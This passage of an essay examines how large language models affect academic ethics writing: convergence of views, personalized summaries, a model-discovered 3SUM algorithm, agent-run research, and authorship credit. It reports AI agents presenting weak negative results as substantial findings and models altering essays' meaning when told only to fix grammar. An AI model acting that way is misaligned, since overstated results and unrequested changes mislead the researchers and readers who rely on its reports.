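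Measures of topic can also miss part of what Erler has in mind. A hundred papers about a hundred different technologies could all recommend the same compromise. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. Those who relied on it heavily were 69% more likely to stay neutral than people without access. But the 55 chose how much to use it, so people without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

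The researchers also had three models revise 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models changed the essays' meaning and tended to shift it in the same direction. The students' own revisions were smaller and more varied. For ethics, this uniformity is more serious than a shared vocabulary, because the author's position is often the point of the paper. It doesn't seem inevitable, since people in the first experiment who used the model mainly for information or criticism wrote essays much like those of people without it.

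### A different version for each reader

Zohny also suggests that uniform writing may matter less because people will stop reading papers in their original form. A reader could have a model turn an article into a dialogue or a short story, or turn several papers into a debate between their authors. Anthropic's Claude could already do this in 2023. Each reader would have their own version, even if the originals were uniform. But readers who have every paper rewritten gain less from a clear original, which weakens Zohny's case for uniform clarity.

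AUTOGEN's makers call personalized reading perhaps Zohny's most important insight. They tried it on his commentary, producing flash cards, slides and summaries tailored to their learning preferences. They also asked Claude 2 for a one-sentence summary that a five-year-old could understand. The summary listed "everyone writing the same way" among the bad things to avoid, but Zohny had said that a uniform, clear style would be welcome in applied ethics. The makers presented the summary as an example of the method's promise and didn't mention the mistake.

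Two other commentators, Laacke and Gauckler, questioned whether models could adequately paraphrase or interpret argumentative texts. The makers replied that models excel at this. They had Claude 2 summarize Laacke and Gauckler's commentary and thought it did fairly well. Erler compares relying on AI summaries to reading only abstracts, which saves time but makes it easy to miss or misunderstand important points.

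Newer models make fewer outright errors. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 answered questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. Reviewers found no invented or distorted claims in any of 75 cases, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 4%. The models' omissions were mostly minor, except on questions about methods, where they often overlooked sample size and possible errors in the papers.

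Tailored summaries have done worse. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested three models on summarizing clinical trial records for three kinds of reader, including patients. All three models regularly added claims that the records didn't support, and no audience consistently got more faithful summaries than the others. According to *Not too long do read* (2025), short model-written summaries of scientific papers can also be less readable than the papers' own abstracts.

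These tests didn't cover philosophical arguments or invented dialogues. A debate between two authors is riskier than a summary because the model has to make up much of what they say. Its guesses may be reasonable, but someone who hasn't read the papers can't tell which arguments the authors actually made. Students and readers from other fields might benefit most from such versions but would also be the least likely to notice a mistake.

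## If models do the work, what is left for scholars?

If models write papers and then rewrite them for each reader, scholars may have little left to do. This is the worry about instrumentalization and alienation. Zohny suggests this future might be worth accepting.

### From copilot to assembly line

The models of 2023 couldn't produce publishable academic writing without substantial human help, so Zohny thinks it may be too early to worry about instrumentalization. But he describes two possible outcomes if models improve. Scholars might become pilots with a machine copilot, steering their disciplines at a high level. Or they might become something like assembly-line workers, who monitor prompts written by other models and supervise pieces of a larger work they don't understand.

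He admits the second future sounds dystopian. But assembly lines also produce goods efficiently and to a consistently high standard, and he thinks a similar system could greatly increase the productivity, reach and impact of research. Scholars may then face a tradeoff between faster discovery and interesting jobs. He adds that if models make scholars' work less creative or rewarding, this "may signal" that the models are advancing their fields better than people could.

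Zohny worries that ideas could converge, that heterodox research could be lost, and that flaws in a model's training could spread through whole disciplines. He also thinks that sacrificing quality and rigor just to cut costs with models would be a poor tradeoff.

### What dull work would show

Supervising a model is dull even when the model does bad research, so whether boredom is a sign of progress depends on why universities gave the work to models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that universities do this in 90% of the fields where models do better research than people, and in 60% of the fields where models do worse but cost less. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely, and then learned that models had made a field's work dull, should become only 60% confident that the models were better. If universities cared only about cost, the two percentages would be equal and the boredom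 would not be evidence of progress.

Zohny partly concedes this in his remark about cost-cutting. Ruling out cost-cutting requires measuring the quality of the research directly, which makes it unnecessary to ask whether the scholars are bored.

The comparison with factories also leaves out the people who make an assembly line reliable. A worker who doesn't understand the car can still test a bolt with a gauge, because an engineer who does understand it decided how wide the bolt should be. If nobody understands the larger work, nobody can set such standards or notice that one is wrong. This makes the spread of flaws a more serious problem than Zohny suggests. Resnik and Hosseini warned that a model may reproduce the biases of the papers it learned from, and that these are hard to spot when they lie in ethical frameworks and cultural assumptions. *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with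 Personalized LLMs* replies that human writing has the same problem and that models can help find such biases. But somebody still has to judge whether a passage the model flags is biased.

It's also unclear why universities would employ these scholars. Universities have no reason to pay for supervision that doesn't improve the research. If it does improve the research, the scholars must understand at least the part they check, and their job is less mindless than Zohny describes. The dull job makes most sense for routine checks, such as whether a cited article exists, but models may soon do those too.

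### What models could do by 2026

Zohny's starting point is out of date in at least some fields. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes on the order of *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and a standard hypothesis in computer science was that no method could lower the exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* with a method whose exponent is 1.9992.

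An internal Anthropic model had found the underlying algorithm. An employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it developed the algorithm instead, in a session of 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with no human input. Anthropic then gave the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had earlier tried similar approaches without success. They simplified and strengthened it, connected it to known results and worked out further consequences. After they finished the paper, an Anthropic model checked the main results in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof.

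The model reached the result first, and these two scholars made it understandable to other people, so they were neither pilots nor assembly-line workers. Researchers who used a ChatGPT model for a follow-up did much the same. According to *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (2026), the first proofs were "complicated and difficult to digest", so the researchers rewrote them from scratch.

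That work matters because the new method hardly saves any time. For a million numbers, *n*² is only about 1% larger than *n*<sup>1.9992</sup>. The result is important mainly because it overturns a belief about what is possible and gives researchers new places to look, which it can do only if they understand it. Understanding was therefore most of what they gained here, whereas Zohny treats it as something scholars might give up in exchange for faster knowledge.

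Models have done less well at research without a clear test of success. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave them to AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

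The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

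Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways, though newer models might do better. Zohny's comparison to a pilot and copilot fits these agents better, at least, because they lacked the judgment to tell a promising direction from a dead end.

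### Whether ethics has a separate product

A mathematical result can be hard to find and easy to check. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* describes a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable 5 that any mathematician can verify by hand. Little in ethics can be checked this way. In *Authorship Without Writing*, Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue that a professor who closely supervises a postdoc's draft is an author of the paper, and that if so, a professor who supervises a model's draft in the same way is an author too. They conclude that the second professor is an author. The proof checker Lean could quickly confirm that this conclusion follows from the premises, but it couldn't settle whether the premises are true, and anyone who rejects the conclusion will dispute one of them.

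So the only final check on an assembly line for ethics would be people thinking about the arguments. Suppose a model recommends the weighted lottery for ventilators that both of Zohny's simulated panels chose, and a hospital adopts it because the model has a good record. The doctors still owe an explanation to the family of a patient who loses the lottery, and they can't give one just by citing the model's record. Even the best policy has a moral defect if nobody can justify it to the people it harms. A policy differs in this way from a drug, which can cure patients even if nobody knows how it works.

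A person doesn't have to write every argument. If a model produces a good argument that a hospital's ethics committee has tested and can defend, the committee has what it needs. A model could also do some parts of ethics without much loss, such as collecting the arguments on a topic or checking whether two policies are consistent.

According to Claude 2's summary of their commentary, Laacke and Gauckler doubt that more output means ethical progress. They see ethics as a critical, reflective and discursive practice, and say that models lack the capabilities for it. They also say that models can't take in the perspectives of the people a moral issue affects, whether through data, representation or empathy. AUTOGEN's makers reply that models can outperform people at turning differing views into consensus statements, and that readers have judged model-written text at least as empathic as human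 text.

The reply answers only part of the objection. A consensus statement can include the views of affected people, particularly if those people can accept or reject it. But text that sounds empathic doesn't show that anyone has considered how a policy would affect a patient. If ethics is partly something people do with one another, better text can help with that activity but can't replace it.

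Tod Chambers takes a similar view in *What If AI Could Be a Bioethics Scholar?* (Hastings Bioethics Forum, 2026). He thinks the field's true value lies in conversations that raise new questions, and compares bioethics to chess, which people still play even though computers beat them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because hospitals need advice in a way that nobody needs the result of a chess game.

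Under Zohny's proposed test, models would also have to surprise scholars with new ideas and identify an accepted practice as wrong before anyone asks about it, as an ethics adviser to the Tuskegee syphilis study should have done. A reader gave the essay to Claude and posted its answer. According to the answer, asking children to agree to treatment is theater, because doctors override a refusal whenever the stakes are high. The answer also included a remedy, with an admission that it resembled existing ideas. The criticism is decent, but Claude produced it after reading an essay that called for criticism of accepted practices.

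### Text without an author's intention

Ostertag, in *Meaning by Courtesy*, objects to the model's text itself. He argues that readers normally assume a writer means something and wrote it in good faith. A model has no intention to communicate, so readers themselves supply any coherence or novelty they find in its text. If they trust it as they would a person's writing, they will overlook falsehoods and contradictions.

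AUTOGEN's makers give three answers. First, words can get their meaning from their literal sense, context or function, whatever the writer intended; courts read treaties partly this way. Second, models learn from text that people wrote with intentions. Third, and most important to them, a person who checks a draft and takes responsibility for it supplies the missing intention, even without changing a word. They had an AUTOGEN model write the last sentence of their reply and endorsed it, which by this standard makes the sentence theirs.

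The 3SUM result counts against Ostertag's claim about coherence. The algorithm came from a model, and it was sound enough for two experts to build on and for Lean to verify the results. His point about trust is harder to answer, because readers can't check most of what they read. The makers' third answer addresses this only if someone has understood the text and vouched for it. Zohny's assembly-line scholars couldn't do that, because they don't follow the arguments in the papers they sign.

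Some readers may care who wrote a text even if every sentence in it is true. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), a forum post, argues that people read partly to engage with the mind that produced the text, so nobody should share a model's writing as if a person had written it. After Zohny's blogging experiment, Practical Ethics left open whether readers want the argument itself or the author's take on it. For a journal article the argument probably matters more, but a reader who finds a gap in it may still want to be able to ask someone about it.

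### Co-creation

AUTOGEN's makers call their idea of good use co-creation. Porsdam Mann and Savulescu describe the user as a "discriminating senior co-author or editor" who checks the output closely for accuracy and fit and refines it over several rounds. They contrast this with simply copying and pasting, which they say amounts to the "instrumentalisation and servitude" of the user.

AUTOGEN's makers think co-creation serves both of the things people want from academia. One is its outcomes, such as new knowledge and cures. The other is a fair process, since scholars compete for a limited number of jobs, grants and honors. Zohny's tradeoff also involves scholars' interest in their work, which this distinction leaves out. Academia could be fair and produce excellent research while scholars are bored and have lost what drew them to the work.

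In their reply, AUTOGEN's makers accept a similar tradeoff, though they don't discuss the assembly line. If models increase the pressure to publish but also bring real progress, the makers would weigh that pressure against society's interest in the results. They also say that how scholars use the time they save is a personal choice, even if other people's expectations constrain it.

Co-creation is good advice for scholars who have time for it, but a model can draft in minutes a paper that takes days to check. Scholars who check carefully will fall behind rivals who don't. Erler suggests, and AUTOGEN's makers agree, that editors, funders and employers should reward quality over quantity. Otherwise, the pressure to keep up could push even conscientious scholars towards Zohny's assembly line.

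### Who gets the credit

Scholars also work for recognition, and the philosopher Sven Nyholm doubts that they'd deserve it for what a fully competent AUTOGEN wrote. He says such a model would be more like a "digital twin", a separate co-author whose work doesn't enhance the scholar's own. When other philosophers wrote in the style of Saul Kripke during his lifetime, nobody thought they were enhancing Kripke's work. Nyholm also imagines an impaired scholar who secretly relies on a model for everything. If other people kept using the model after the scholar died, its papers would hardly enhance the dead scholar's work, so Nyholm asks why its earlier papers should have enhanced that work while the scholar was alive.

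Another commentator, McMillan, is more willing to give the original author credit. McMillan thinks that if Jorge Luis Borges had trained a model and wanted it to keep writing for him after his death, its stories might count as Borges's.

AUTOGEN's makers would give unimpaired scholars credit in proportion to how much they contribute and how good their contribution is. They point out that heads of biomedical laboratories already put their names on papers that junior colleagues drafted. Unlike a junior colleague, a model isn't treated unfairly when it is left off the list of authors. But the comparison could equally mean that laboratory heads get too much credit. Hurshman and colleagues accept that possibility and conclude that journals must either count such use of models as authorship or revise their authorship criteria for people too.

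Under the medical editors' criteria they rely on, an author must contribute substantially to the work's conception or data, draft it or revise it critically, approve the final version, and be accountable for its accuracy. A professor who supplies a thesis and criticizes the model's drafts can meet all four criteria without writing any of the text. Zohny's assembly-line scholars probably couldn't, because they get their prompts from other models and can't critically revise an argument they don't understand. In *Doing ethics with AI*, Earp (2025) treats even the professor's case as an open question.

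Early results from a survey on credit by AUTOGEN's makers favored users of personalized models. The full results later appeared in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, for which Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who skimmed a blog post and then published it. Depending on the version, Robin had made the post with a standard model, with a model personalized on Robin's earlier writing, or without a model. The post proved either helpful or harmful, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

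The table shows the differences in credit for the helpful post, in points.

| Country | Personalized over standard | No model over standard | No model over personalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 14.3 | 18.5 | 4.2 (not significant) |
| United States | 17.6 | 24.7 | 7.2 (not significant) |
| China | 5.1 (not significant) | 11.8 | 6.7 (not significant) |
| Singapore | 17.6 | – | – |

Singapore has no figures for writing without a model because a programming error spoiled that part of the survey. For the harmful post, the type of model made a significant difference to blame only in China, where the personalized model brought slightly more blame. That difference was no longer significant once Earp and colleagues adjusted for participants' experience with models and attitudes to technology.

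Robin does almost nothing in this story, so the experiment doesn't test co-creation. It suggests that people will credit a careless user for work done years earlier, whereas the makers would base credit on what the user contributed to the new text. Personalization may not fully restore credit. Robin scored slightly higher without a model than with a personalized one in all three countries where the two were compared, though chance could explain each difference. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty*, with 774 British participants, reports that personalization brought a similar gain in credit for paintings.

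Getting credit from others wouldn't necessarily make scholars feel connected to their work. People can also feel connected to writing that is less their own than they think. Those who edited AI drafts for Baumler and colleagues felt that the results represented their own style, although the texts remained closer to the model's. Scholars might therefore hand over much of their writing without feeling alienated, which is another reason not to judge how models affect a field by how its scholars feel.

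### Losing the skill to supervise

Varma warned that relying too much on models can weaken the skills users need to get good work out of them. The danger is greatest for beginners, the people Zohny most wants to help with impersonator models. An experienced philosopher who stops drafting can still draw on years of practice when a model's argument looks wrong. A student who has always had a model may produce equally good papers at first, but be much worse at noticing when one is bad.

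Co-creation depends on that ability. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could simplify a machine's algorithm because they had spent years on such problems, including on attempts that failed. In an example from Hurshman and colleagues, one professor has a postdoc draft her paper and another has a model do it. Both professors make the same contribution and may well be equally good authors. But the postdoc learns how to write a paper and may one day supervise other people's, while nobody gets that training when a model writes the draft.
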